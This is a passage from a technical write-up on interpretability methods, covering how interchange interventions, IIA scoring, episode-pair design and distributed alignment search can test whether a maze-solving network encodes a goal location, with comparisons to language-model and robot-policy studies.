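IIA for the maze network would normally be computed from the most probable of the five actions. The score is easy to interpret, but it ignores how far the probabilities moved. Suppose the agent model predicts "left", and a swap raises the probability of "left" from 0.05 to 0.40 while "right" falls from 0.90 to 0.45. That swap counts as a failure, the same as one that changes nothing, while a swap that raises "left" from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a complete success.

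The alternative is to compare whole distributions. After an interchange intervention, *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers in words, compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the agent model predicts one action with certainty, the divergence of the network's distribution from that prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the network's probability for the predicted action. In the first example, the divergence falls from 3.0 to 0.9, which shows that the intervention partly succeeded.

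However, this score is also raised by ordinary uncertainty. If the network normally gives the correct action a probability of 0.8, even a perfect swap will score 0.22 instead of zero. The experimenter could instead compare the swapped run with the network's output when the cheese really is at the new square. But this compares the network with itself, so it doesn't test whether *f* is the right rule.

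Robot policies often output continuous movements, which almost never match exactly, so researchers measure the distance between actions and compare it with the distance without the swap. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test of this kind on the robot policy OpenVLA, using 100 examples in which the target changes. The average distance between the robot's action and the action for the new target rose from 1.290 before the swap to 1.344 after it, so the swap made the match slightly worse on average.

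In an open grid, several first steps can be equally good, which can't happen in the loop-free mazes. If the old goal is up and to the right and the new one is down and to the right, "right" is an optimal move for both, so a swap with no effect could be scored as a success. Arghal and colleagues count any optimal action as correct when they score behaviour, but for swaps they keep only pairs in which the old and new goals have no optimal action in common.

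Ties also affect comparisons of whole distributions. When Arghal and colleagues measure how far the agent's behaviour is from optimal, their reference policy splits its probability equally among the optimal actions. An agent that always chooses "up" where "up" and "right" are equally good never makes a mistake, yet its distance from this reference would be 0.31 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. A model of the agent that breaks ties by a fixed rule would be just as arbitrary, so it is better for the model to predict a set of acceptable actions.

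### One step or a whole route

A swap in one forward pass tests one decision. The maze network has no memory, so at the next step it responds to the real cheese location again, and the mouse may turn back. To test a whole route, the experimenter has to repeat the swap at every step. As the mouse moves, its position may no longer match the one in the source picture that produced the stored activations. The experimenter can reuse those activations or make a new source picture at each step with the mouse in its current position.

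A whole route tests the location more precisely than a single step, because one step to the left is consistent with every goal on the left branch. If the mouse walks to the source's square and stops there, its route identifies that square. To predict a whole route, the agent model needs a rule for what happens on arrival, since there is no cheese on the square to end the episode.

The disadvantage is that errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps had an independent 95% chance of matching the agent model, only 36% of routes would match at every step. After the first mismatch, the mouse is also in a different position from the one the agent model predicted, so later mismatches are hard to interpret.

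*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of robots that follow written instructions. It records a policy's inputs during one successful run, then changes only the instruction at each point where the policy plans its next movements. The same approach would work for goal swaps. An experimenter would record the pictures from one base episode and do a swap on each, without ever letting the altered actions move the mouse. Steps from the same episode are not independent evidence. Twenty steps along one corridor may amount to little more than a single test, so the experimenter should calculate the margin of error from the number of episodes.

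### Filtering out episodes that already fail

Researchers often drop episodes in which the high-level model is already wrong without a swap. Chang and colleagues keep a pair of multiple-choice questions only if the language model answers both correctly, and Arghal and colleagues keep a pair only if the agent moves optimally in both grids. They do this because a failed swap is hard to interpret if the mouse was already ignoring the cheese. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong activations, or the mouse may still be ignoring the cheese.

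Wu and colleagues found that the score varied with whether the model answered the questions correctly. Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly, and the causal model with a variable for each bound had a best IIA of 0.86. The best IIA was 0.88 on questions that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on a set that it answered incorrectly.

But filtering also removes evidence against the agent model. Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA is just the accuracy of the high-level model's predictions when the base and the source are the same input. An episode where the agent model mispredicts the network's behaviour without a swap is therefore already a counterexample to the exact claim. After filtering, the experimenter can conclude only that the network uses the goal location in episodes where the agent model already predicts its behaviour.

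This would be a serious limitation in the maze. In Mini and colleagues' test, the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of runs. If the experimenter drew base and source episodes independently and kept only pairs in which the mouse reached the cheese both times, about 51% of pairs would remain. A perfect IIA on those pairs would not show what the network does in the other half, including every maze where the mouse does not reach the cheese.

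Failed episodes can also contain useful evidence. Llama-3.1-8B gets many questions about months wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from prompts like this into ordinary addition problems. In 63% of these swaps, the model output the correct sum, which for this example is 10 + 20 = 30. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month, and a filter on correct answers would have discarded them. Similarly, a maze in which the mouse walks to the corner could still supply a usable cheese location to an episode in which the mouse goes for the cheese.

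It is therefore better to report the IIA with and without the filter, along with the share of pairs dropped. The experimenter can also improve the agent model so that fewer pairs need to be filtered. Wu and colleagues note that IIA can reach 100% for a network that makes mistakes, provided the high-level model explains the mistakes. The model with a switch between cheese and corner is an attempt at this, because it makes a run to the corner a prediction that can be tested.

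## Which pairs of episodes separate a goal location from its rivals?

The simplest way to make a pair of episodes is to move only the cheese. With such pairs, an interchange intervention can reach an IIA of 100% on a network that has no goal variable, because several rival explanations predict the same action. To find out what the swapped activations carry, the experimenter also needs pairs in which the mouse's position or the maze differs.

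### Swapping a whole layer

Suppose all the information that gets from the picture to the action passes through one layer. The network has no memory, and no connection bypasses the layer. We can then write the network as two functions: *E* turns the picture into the layer's activations, and *D* turns those activations into an action. If the experimenter overwrites the entire layer, *D* receives nothing from the base picture:

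```
N(b; H ← H(s)) = D(E(s)) = N(s)
```

The agent model takes the maze and the agent's position from the base, and the goal location from the source. If the two pictures differ only in where the goal is, they share the same maze and position, so the prediction is just the agent model's action for the source picture:

```
f(maze(b), position(b), G(s)) = f(maze(s), position(s), G(s)) = A(s)
```

The swap therefore succeeds whenever N(s) = A(s), that is, whenever the agent model correctly predicts what the network does in the source episode without intervention. Over many pairs, the IIA equals the agent model's behavioural accuracy on the source episodes, which an observer could measure without examining the network's internals.

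This can be misleading. The lookup network in the corridor has an IIA of 100%, although it has no goal variable. Its 20 units make up a whole layer, so if we move the cheese and copy all 20, the network gives the source's action, which always matches the agent model.

A whole-layer swap is still a good way to check the code. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses one on a small language model trained on a parity task and a bracket-matching task. It copies activations from a run on an intact input into a run on a corrupted one, at the position where the model gives its answer. At the last of the model's 24 blocks, the swap recovers exactly 100% of the difference between the two runs. Only the final read-out follows that block, so a lower figure would have indicated a bug. One block earlier, the swap recovers 97.5% on parity and 98.4% on brackets, and *Refit the Probe* treats only this earlier block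 as informative.

Mini and colleagues avoided the problem by swapping only 11 of the 128 channels at a layer halfway through the maze network. The other 117 channels kept their values from the base picture, so the arithmetic didn't guarantee the result.

Some robot experiments are much closer to the trivial case. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied π0.5, which generates its movements in an 18-layer component called the action expert. They recorded the expert's activations during one task, then used them to overwrite the activations in its last two layers while the robot was given a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. But hardly any computation comes after those two layers, so the result would be much the same whether the activations held a destination, a path or motor commands. Grant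 and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same length, which steered the robot towards the recorded task no more often than chance. This shows that the recorded activations matter, but not which of those things they hold.

### One swap, four predictions

A partial swap can also transfer something other than the goal location. Late in the network, a few activations might hold a score for each action, and copying them would transfer the source's action as reliably as copying the whole layer. Or the activations might hold the goal's position relative to the agent, such as "two squares to the right", instead of the goal's own square.

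An example on a small grid separates these possibilities. Squares have coordinates (x, y), both running from 0 to 6, with y increasing upwards. There are walls at (5,2), (5,3) and (5,4).

```
y
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   a  .  g  .  A  #  .
3   .  .  .  .  .  #  .
2   .  .  .  .  .  #  .
1   .  .  .  .  G  .  .
0   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
    0  1  2  3  4  5  6   x

A, G = agent and goal in the base episode
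a, g = agent and goal in the source episode
```

In the base episode the agent is at (4,4) and the goal at (4,1), so the agent moves down. In the source episode the agent is at (0,4) and the goal at (2,4), so it moves right. After a swap, each explanation predicts a different action:

- Absolute goal: the activations hold the square (2,4). From (4,4), the agent moves left.
- Displacement: the activations hold "two squares to the right of the agent", which from (4,4) means (6,4). The wall is in the way. Going over the top takes four steps and going underneath takes eight, so the agent moves up.
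- Copied action: the agent moves right, into the wall.
- No effect: the agent still moves down.

The wall and the different starting squares are both essential. In an open grid, the best move depends only on the displacement, so copying the displacement and copying the action would give the same result for every pair (as long as the agent breaks ties consistently). If the source agent had also started at (4,4), its goal at (2,4) would have been two squares to its left, and it would have moved left. The absolute goal, the displacement and the copied action would then all predict "left", so the swap could rule out only the explanation that it has no effect.

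In the loop-free mazes of the cheese game, most squares don't suit this test. A corridor square has only two open directions, so the base goal, the source goal and the displaced goal can't all lie in different directions. At a T-junction they can, and the copied action can point in the fourth direction, into a wall, as it does here. The experimenter should therefore pick base pictures with the mouse at a junction and check that the displaced goal lands on an open square.

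### A precedent in language models

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used the same kind of design to study how language models look up facts in a text. Their base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The source text shuffles the pairings, so that Ann is in the second clause and loves pie, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the last word of the source into the base. What the model then answers depends on what those activations hold:

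| What the activations hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause (the second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

"Pie" is also the source's own answer, so this pair can't distinguish a pointer to the word from a copy of the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built a second set of pairs, in which the source's answer is a word that doesn't occur in the base text, such as "cod". A pointer to "cod" would fail in the base text, whereas a copied answer would still produce "cod". The model didn't answer "cod" after a swap at the layer they mainly studied, but it did after a swap one layer later. So the same kind of swap can transfer a pointer at one layer and a finished answer at the next, and an experimenter who swaps goals has to expect something similar.

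A maze version of this check would use a source whose goal lies on a square that is a wall in the base maze. If the intervention copied the source's action, the network would still output that action, but if it copied the goal location, the network would have no route to it. The agent model makes no prediction for such a pair, so the experimenter should leave it out of the IIA and use it only to detect copied actions.

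The results also show why it helps to record which rival a wrong answer supports. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, in texts with 20 clauses, clause position explained only about 20% of answers when the clause was in the middle of the list. Earlier studies had concluded that language models look up facts by clause position, but the best evidence came from texts with two or three clauses. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from clauses close to the predicted position, which suggests that the model stored position imprecisely. In one of the models, all three mechanisms combined matched the distribution of answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the clauses as equally likely.

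If a goal swap on the grid gave "left" in 60% of trials and "up" in 30%, an IIA of 0.60 would not show the "up" result. That result matters because the network might be using both an absolute location and a displacement.

### Building the pairs

At minimum, the predicted action should differ from both the base's action and the source's. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) enforces the first condition by choosing pairs whose predicted output always differs from the base's output. With this condition alone, a swap that has no effect can't match the prediction, but a swap that copies the source's output still can.

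In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) chose both inputs by working backwards from the output they wanted. Their networks read a sequence of symbols and repeat it. To test for the output "b d a c", they made a base "X d Y c" and a source "b 4 a 1", then tried to move only what the network had stored about the first and third symbols from the source to the base. The network can produce the target only by combining the two inputs. In a later experiment they swapped one symbol at a time because, they note, swapping more could replace most of the stored information and make the task artificially easy.

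For a goal location, one can work backwards in the same way: choose the action the swap should produce, then look for a base and a source in which the agent does something else. A single pair is rarely enough, however. On the grid, the swapped activations might carry the source agent's position as well as its goal. The network would then choose a move as if it were at (0,4) and heading for (2,4), and would go right, just as it would with a copied action. Four moves can't distinguish five explanations, but several sources can. The base in this table is always the one above, and the last five columns give the action after the swap:

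| Source agent | Source goal | Source walls | Absolute goal | Displacement | Agent position and goal | Copied action | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | (2,4) | as in base | left | left | left | left | down |
| (0,4) | (2,4) | as in base | left | up | right | right | down |
| (0,4) | (2,4) | (1,3), (1,4) | left | up | right | up | down |
| (2,1) | (4,1) | none | down | up | right | right | down |

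Each explanation has a different column, so the four results together identify which one is right, if any of them is. Moving the agent separates an absolute goal from a displacement. Changing the source's walls separates a copied action from a copied position and goal, because the source agent now has to go up and around a wall that doesn't exist in the base.

The pair in which only the goal moves (the top row) can't separate the rivals, but it is worth keeping because it gives the cleanest behavioural contrast and a good first screen for a swap. Every explanation except "no effect" predicts that the agent will move left after the swap. If the agent still moves down, the experimenter can reject the other four explanations for those activations in that pair.

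The experimenter can also compute a separate IIA for each explanation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. They compared three causal models that all predicted the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly. A model that first computes whether the objects in each pair match reached an IIA of 1.00, while one that only stores the identity of the first object never exceeded 0.55.

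A variable that seems to hold a relation, such as a displacement, may instead hold the separate items being related. In the same study, Geiger and colleagues found a part of a language model's activations that appeared to record whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". Swapping it gave an IIA of 100%. But they could split this part further and swap the identity of just one of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%, so the model had stored the two words separately, without the relation between them. In the network that compares objects, the same split gave an IIA of about 50%, no better than chance, so that network had stored the relation itself.

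A displacement is also a relation, between the goal and the agent. If a swap on the grid seems to transfer a displacement, the experimenter should check whether a smaller part of the same activations transfers only the goal's square. If swapping that part sends the agent left, the network has stored an absolute goal location alongside the agent's position.

A goal's "absolute" location can also mean more than one thing. In the maze game, it could be the goal's position in the picture or its position relative to the maze's top-right corner. These are the same when the two mazes have the same size but differ when a smaller maze has a border of padding, so the pairs should include mazes of different sizes. Similarly, Grant and colleagues concluded that the robot's movements are tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace, but acknowledged that the coordinates could be relative to the scene. They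 did not try shifting the whole simulated scene, which would have distinguished the two.

In a test on a real robot arm, the object from the recorded task was moved by 10 to 15 cm. With the recorded activations injected, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without them, it went to the new one. This rules out that the injected activations make the arm track the object, but the arm would also end at the old position if it were replaying the recorded movements. Starting the arm from a different place, the equivalent of moving the agent on the grid, could separate a copied destination from copied movements, because a policy with a copied destination should correct for the new start. The swap would have to happen early enough in the network for later layers to make that correction.

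These rules all apply to testing. Careful pairing may matter less when researchers are still searching for the activations that carry a variable. Muratore and Mathis varied the pairing of base and source prompts separately from the target answer used in training, and found that curated pairs added little on their own.

### The same goal in another maze

The bottom row of the table is a same-goal control. The source has a different maze and agent position, but its goal is on the same square as the base's. If the swapped activations carry only the goal location, the swap replaces (4,1) with (4,1), and the agent should still move down.

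Mini and colleagues used this design in the maze network. They write the activations at their chosen layer as a function of the maze layout, the cheese's position and the mouse's position. They hypothesized that the 11 channels affect the mouse's decisions almost entirely through the cheese's position. To test this, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from other mazes, some with the cheese on the same square and some with it elsewhere. The same-square swaps changed the action much less often, but they still sometimes changed it, so Mini and colleagues infer that the channels also have a weak influence through something else.

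A failed control can also show what else the activations carry. On the grid, a move up would suggest a displacement, and a move right would suggest a copied action or agent position. If the experimenter changes only the walls in some controls and only the agent's position in others, the failures will show whether the activations also carry information about the walls or about the agent's position.

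In a control where the source and base episodes share a goal, their actions should differ. Otherwise the control can't detect a swap that only copies the source's action. In the control runs of Arghal and colleagues, the correct action was the same in both episodes, so such a swap would have passed every run.

### Seeing the cheese and going for it

On the grid, the agent always heads for the goal it perceives. In the cheese game, the mouse sometimes heads for the corner instead of the cheese. The 11 channels could encode either the cheese's position, whether or not the mouse is going there, or the mouse's destination.

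A reader raised this objection in a comment on the online account of the maze study. The account had described channel 55, one of the 11, as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. The reader asked why the channel wasn't the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since one would expect moving the cheese to change the mouse's belief rather than its motivation.

The authors replied that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is counts as redirecting its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant roughly the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards some region of the maze, where that region follows the cheese if there is any. They argued that any motivation must eventually break down into steps that don't look like motivation on their own. They added that different channels holding the cheese's position seem to make the mouse more likely to pursue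 the cheese under slightly different conditions, so each channel might feed into its own cheese-seeking computation.

The reader accepted that motivations are made of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with more complicated plans. The authors agreed, and said they were mainly interested in how motivations are structured.

This dispute is partly about what "motivation" means. If it covers the whole pathway from seeing the cheese to moving towards it, then a channel that records the cheese's position is part of motivation by definition. But that definition doesn't settle the factual question of whether these activations change when the mouse pursues something else and the cheese stays where it is.

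Mazes with two candidate targets can separate the goal the mouse pursues from the perceived position of the cheese. The experimenter first runs the unaltered network on each maze to see whether the mouse ends up at the cheese or the corner. They then choose a base and a source that have the cheese on the same square, but where the source mouse goes to the cheese and the base mouse goes to the corner. Such pairs should exist, because Mini and colleagues found that the mouse is less likely to pursue cheese at the end of a longer path, and different walls can lengthen the path without moving the cheese. The base mouse should still go to the corner if the swapped channels hold the perceived position of the cheese, but should turn towards the cheese if they hold the pursued goal.

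This could also help explain why some same-square swaps changed the action. Even when the cheese is on the same square in two mazes, the mice may be pursuing different goals. If most of the unexpected changes came from pairs in which one mouse was going for the cheese and the other for the corner, the choice of target might explain them. If the changes were equally common when both mice had the same target, walls or positions would be a better explanation.

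A second kind of pair makes the two readings predict different turns. Suppose the base mouse is at a junction, where it goes left to reach its cheese, and the corner is to the right. In the source maze, the cheese is on a square that the base mouse would reach by going up, but the source mouse ignores it and heads for the corner. If the swap transfers the cheese's perceived position, the base mouse should go up. If it transfers the goal being pursued, the base mouse should go right, and if it has no effect, the base mouse should still go left. If the source mouse's next step is down, the pair can also detect a copied action, which would send the base mouse down.

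The choice between cheese and corner may depend on where the cheese seems to be. The swapped position could switch the network's choice to the corner, and the mouse would then go right under either reading. The experimenter can guard against this by first putting real cheese on the new square in the base maze and checking that the mouse goes up to get it.

If the cheese channels hold only the cheese's perceived position, the agent model with a switch can still be correct. The goal location would then be in other activations, after the switch. Swapping those activations should be able to send the mouse to the corner even when the cheese channels hold the cheese's position.

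Language models offer a more direct way to separate the two, because each attention head compares a query with keys from earlier in the text and copies the values that go with the best matches. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) swaps the query, which determines what counts as a match, separately from the keys and values, which determine what can be matched and copied. This resembles the difference between pursuing something and perceiving where it is, although a single head's query need not represent the agent's goal. The maze network is convolutional and has no such built-in division.

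Arghal and colleagues also built grids that would suit a test with two targets. They added a key that opened nothing and told the language-model agent to reach the goal square. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it. The agent collected that key 67.3% of the time. The key's position is in the text in every run, but the agent goes to the key only in some runs. An experimenter could therefore keep the key on the same square in the base and the source, and test whether a swap changes whether the agent goes to get it.

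## How is the part of the network that carries the goal found?

Researchers must propose a set of activations before they can test it with a pair of episodes. The maze network has 32,768 activations at its middle layer, and the goal location might be encoded in a few channels or in a pattern spread across all of them. Researchers propose an alignment, which matches the goal location to part of the network, by looking at the activations, by searching over sets of neurons (units with one activation each), or by training a change of coordinates that separates the goal location from other information.

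### Whole channels and neurons

Mini and colleagues picked their 11 channels by eye, choosing ones whose high values moved with the cheese. This works in a convolutional network because a person can lay a channel over the maze. But a person will notice a bright spot in one channel much sooner than a pattern across channels, such as channel 3 being high while channel 90 is low. Choosing by eye also favors channels from which one can decode the cheese's position, whether or not the network uses them.

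A computer can instead try many sets and keep the one with the highest IIA. It can't try them all, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 11 channels out of 128. Geiger and colleagues limited their search to sets of neighbouring neurons, sliding a window along the layer. In the network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, the best window had an IIA of 0.60. A learned alignment reached 1.00, and a set of neurons they derived from it reached 0.73, so the best window was not the best set.

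Gradient descent can also learn which neurons to swap. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate causal variables in language models, found that this was a strong baseline. Choosing among principal components or sparse autoencoder features, two popular ways of re-expressing activations, worked no better than choosing among neurons. The best method overall was distributed alignment search, which isn't limited to whole neurons.

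### Distributed alignment search

Swapping whole neurons fails when the same neurons carry two variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold a rotated version of the inputs:

```
n₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂
n₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

output = true if n₁ + n₂ > 1.8
```

Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the output to "true". If we copy *n*₁ from the source, the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the output is still "false". Copying *n*₂ instead also leaves the output "false". But rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees gives *x*₁ as the first coordinate and *x*₂ as the second. If we copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate forward again, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, which add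 up to 1.88, and the output is "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation like this when nobody knows it in advance. It treats the *d* activations at a layer as a vector *h* and uses a *d*×*d* matrix *R* that rotates vectors without stretching them. Each swap has three steps:

1. Rotate the activations from the base and from the source with *R*.
2. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
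3. Rotate the result back and finish the base's forward pass.

These steps amount to a single formula:

```
h_new = P·h_source + (I − P)·h_base,   where P = R_kᵀ·R_k
```

*R*ₖ consists of the first *k* rows of *R*, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P* picks out the part of a vector that lies in a *k*-dimensional subspace, and *I* − *P* picks out the rest. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that many swaps of individual neurons are the special case where the rotation leaves vectors unchanged. The swap then copies the values of some neurons from the source and leaves the others unchanged. Picking channels by eye, searching over neurons and DAS therefore all use the same kind of swap, but they allow different choices of *P*.

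To train *R* for the maze, the experimenter runs many swaps and compares each result with the agent model's action:

```
L(R) = −(1/n) · Σ ln p( aᵢ | bᵢ; h ← P·h(sᵢ) + (I − P)·h(bᵢ) )

aᵢ = f(maze(bᵢ), position(bᵢ), G(sᵢ))
```

The loss *L* is low when the network gives a high probability to the predicted action *a*ᵢ after the swap. Gradient descent can't use IIA as the training signal, because IIA changes only when the most probable action changes, and a small adjustment to *R* can make *a*ᵢ more probable without changing which action is most probable. Training changes only *R*. The network's parameters and the agent model stay fixed, so the network can't learn to use a goal location during the search.

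The experimenter still has to choose the layer and *k*. If *k* is too small, a correct hypothesis can get a mediocre score. For a 16-neuron layer of the network that compares objects, Geiger and colleagues report an IIA of 0.88 with one coordinate per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight.

### Learning the size of the subspace

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over *k*. For a layer with 1,024 activations, that could mean training 1,024 rotations. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced in their study of Alpaca, learns *k* together with the rotation. It gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and blends the source with the base accordingly. For a single variable, a slightly simplified version is:

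```
h_new = R⁻¹·( m ∘ R·h_source + (1 − m) ∘ R·h_base )

mᵢ = sigmoid( (b − i) / β )
```

The symbol ∘ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The boundary *b* is a learned number. The temperature β controls how sharp the boundary is, and Wu and colleagues lower it from 50 to 0.1 during training. If *b* is 10, the first coordinate starts with a weight of 0.54 and the sixtieth with 0.27, so both affect the output and training can use their effects to adjust the boundary. If *b* is still 10 at the end of training, the first nine coordinates have weights close to 1, and those from the eleventh on have weights close to 0. For the final test, Wu and colleagues set every weight to exactly 0 or 1.

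In Alpaca, each variable they located needed only 5–10% of the 4,096 coordinates. In runs that found no alignment, the boundary shrank to zero.

The loss rewards correct predictions but doesn't penalise a large subspace. If the mazes in each training pair differ only in the cheese's position, swapping the whole layer would score well, so the boundary could grow to include every coordinate. The pairs should therefore also differ in the mouse's position and the walls.

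### Directions and peaks

Researchers have mostly used DAS on language models, where a variable may correspond to a few directions in activation space. In a convolutional network, a goal location may instead correspond to a peak in an activation map, which behaves differently in a swap.

For example, a channel in the five-square corridor might hold 1 at the goal's square and 0 elsewhere. With the goal on square 5 in the base and square 2 in the source, the maps are:

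```
base:    (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
source:  (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
```

A linear probe can read the location perfectly. It multiplies the five activations by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and adds the results, which gives 2 for square 5 and −1 for square 2. It would be natural to conclude that the location is a single direction and to swap only that direction. The result is:

```
swapped: (0.6, 0.3, 0, −0.3, 0.4)
```

The probe's output for this map is −1, which still indicates square 2. But the highest value is on square 1, and the next highest is on the old goal square. A network that heads for the peak would go to the wrong square, even though the probe indicates that the swap worked. Exchanging one peak for another among all five squares takes a four-dimensional subspace, and for a single 16×16 map it could take 255 dimensions. A DAS experiment with *k* = 2, one coordinate for the row and one for the column,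 could therefore fail completely on a network that does store the goal's location.

The experimenter must also decide which activations a rotation may mix. A rotation matrix for the whole layer has 32,768² entries, or about 1.07 billion. Wu and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training a matrix of 1.6 billion entries would need more memory than one of their A100 graphics processors had. Geiger and colleagues suggest learning only the rows that define the subspace. With *k* = 256, this would reduce the layer's matrix to about 8.4 million entries, but training would still have to learn separately what a goal looks like in each part of the map.

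A convolutional network suggests a much smaller matrix. At each of the 256 map positions there are 128 activations, one per channel. The experimenter can apply the same 128×128 rotation at every position and swap the same *k* mixtures of channels:

```
h_new(x, y) = P·h_source(x, y) + (I − P)·h_base(x, y)   for every position (x, y)
```

Even with *k* = 1, this swaps 256 numbers, a complete map of one mixture of channels. It removes the base's peak and brings in the source's peak, wherever they are. The main options differ in how much they assume:

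| What the experimenter learns | Entries | Assumption about the goal location |
|---|---|---|
| Which channels to swap | 128 | It has certain channels to itself |
| One rotation shared by all positions | 16,384 | It is the same mixture of channels everywhere |
| A separate rotation for each position | 4,194,304 | The mixture may vary, but each position can be handled alone |
| One rotation of the whole layer | 1,073,741,824 | It can be any linear pattern across channels and positions |

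The shared rotation is the most natural starting point because convolutional layers encode a pattern in a similar way wherever it occurs in the picture, as *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The encoding can differ near the edges, where the filters run into padding. Later stages of the network may also respond differently to the same peak in different places. For instance, the mouse might ignore a peak far from the top-right corner even if the swap put it there correctly.

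Research on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, provides some support for spatial codes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained probes to predict from which direction the agent would step onto a square and which way it would push a box off it. Probes that read a 7×7 patch of the network's maps did little better than probes that read a single position. In another Sokoban network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found individual channels that directly represent planned movement in one direction. These results concern planned moves, not goals, but they suggest that experimenters should try channels and shared rotations before a rotation of the whole layer.

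Swapping a whole map also copies any information the same mixture carries about the source's walls. To reduce this, the experimenter could limit the swap to two patches, one around the base's goal and one around the source's goal. Both are necessary, because swapping only the patch around the source's goal would leave the network with two peaks. The patches also need a margin, because the game grid is 25 squares wide and the map is only 16 cells wide, so neighbouring squares can fall in the same cell.

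Another option is to replace the rotation with a nonlinear alignment map, which could turn a peak into a pair of coordinates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods located causal variables substantially better in a competition based on the MIB benchmark. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) finds spurious variables even with linear maps barely more flexible than rotations.

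### A list of answers in place of an agent model

DAS needs an agent model that the experimenter can run, since the model supplies the predicted action for every training pair. Muratore and Mathis observe that the score depends only on this prediction, not on how the model produced it. Their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), therefore requires the experimenter to write only a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for how the answer should transfer from the source to the base.

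One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts. The options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the correct option, brown, is second. The variable is the position of the correct option, the list of answers is "X, C, P, A", and the rule is that the base question takes on the source question's position. If the correct option in the source question is fourth, the language model should answer "A" to the coconut question after the swap.

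If the model gives "C" a probability of 0.70 and the three other labels 0.05 each, the four probabilities add up to 0.85. Dividing each by 0.85 gives the model's "reading" of the variable, which is 0.82 for "C" and 0.06 for each of the others. PSI pairs questions at random and trains *P* so that the base's reading after the swap matches the source's reading. Both readings come from the model's own probabilities, so the training doesn't require the correct answers.

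Muratore and Mathis compared PSI with the published DAS scores for 12 model-variable pairs from the MIB benchmark. At its best layer, PSI matched or beat DAS on ten pairs and was about a point behind on the other two, but it had used more training data and updates than DAS. When they retrained DAS with an equal budget on one multiple-choice variable, the two methods were about equally accurate. DAS scored 91.7%, and PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on how it treated probability outside the list. On a separate task about the country, continent and language of cities, PSI scored lower than DAS in all six comparisons.

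PSI has a clearer advantage when the model makes mistakes. Muratore and Mathis tested it on science questions, including 111 pairs where the model answered the source question wrongly. After a PSI swap, the model gave its wrong answer from the source in 85.9% of these pairs, compared with 72.1% when the swap used a subspace trained on the correct answers. A similar advantage could matter in the maze, where the mouse often fails to do what the simplest agent model predicts.

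The list is harder to write for a goal location. It needs an entry for every square where the goal could be, giving the first step towards it from the base mouse's position. A list of only the four moves, with the rule that the base takes the source's move, would train *P* to copy the source's action, which is one of the rival explanations the experimenter wants to rule out. Writing the full list requires the route-finding rule *f*, which PSI was supposed to make unnecessary. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge the same problem with carrying in addition, where listing the possible answers requires solving the sum. PSI also assumes that all the answers on the list are different, but many squares in a maze share a first step.

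But an experimenter could still get the target from the network by putting real cheese on the source's goal square in the base maze, running the unaltered network, and using its action probabilities as the target for the swap. This wouldn't require *f* or a rule for when the mouse prefers the corner. It would save little work in loop-free mazes, where *f* takes a few lines of code, but it could help with robot policies whose correct movements nobody can write down.

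The experimenter would still have to decide which variable to look for, choose the layer and *k*, and build pairs of inputs that distinguish a goal location from the alternatives. A successful swap would have the same effect as moving the cheese, but that wouldn't establish that the network chooses actions by the rule *f*.

### Held-out mazes and goal squares

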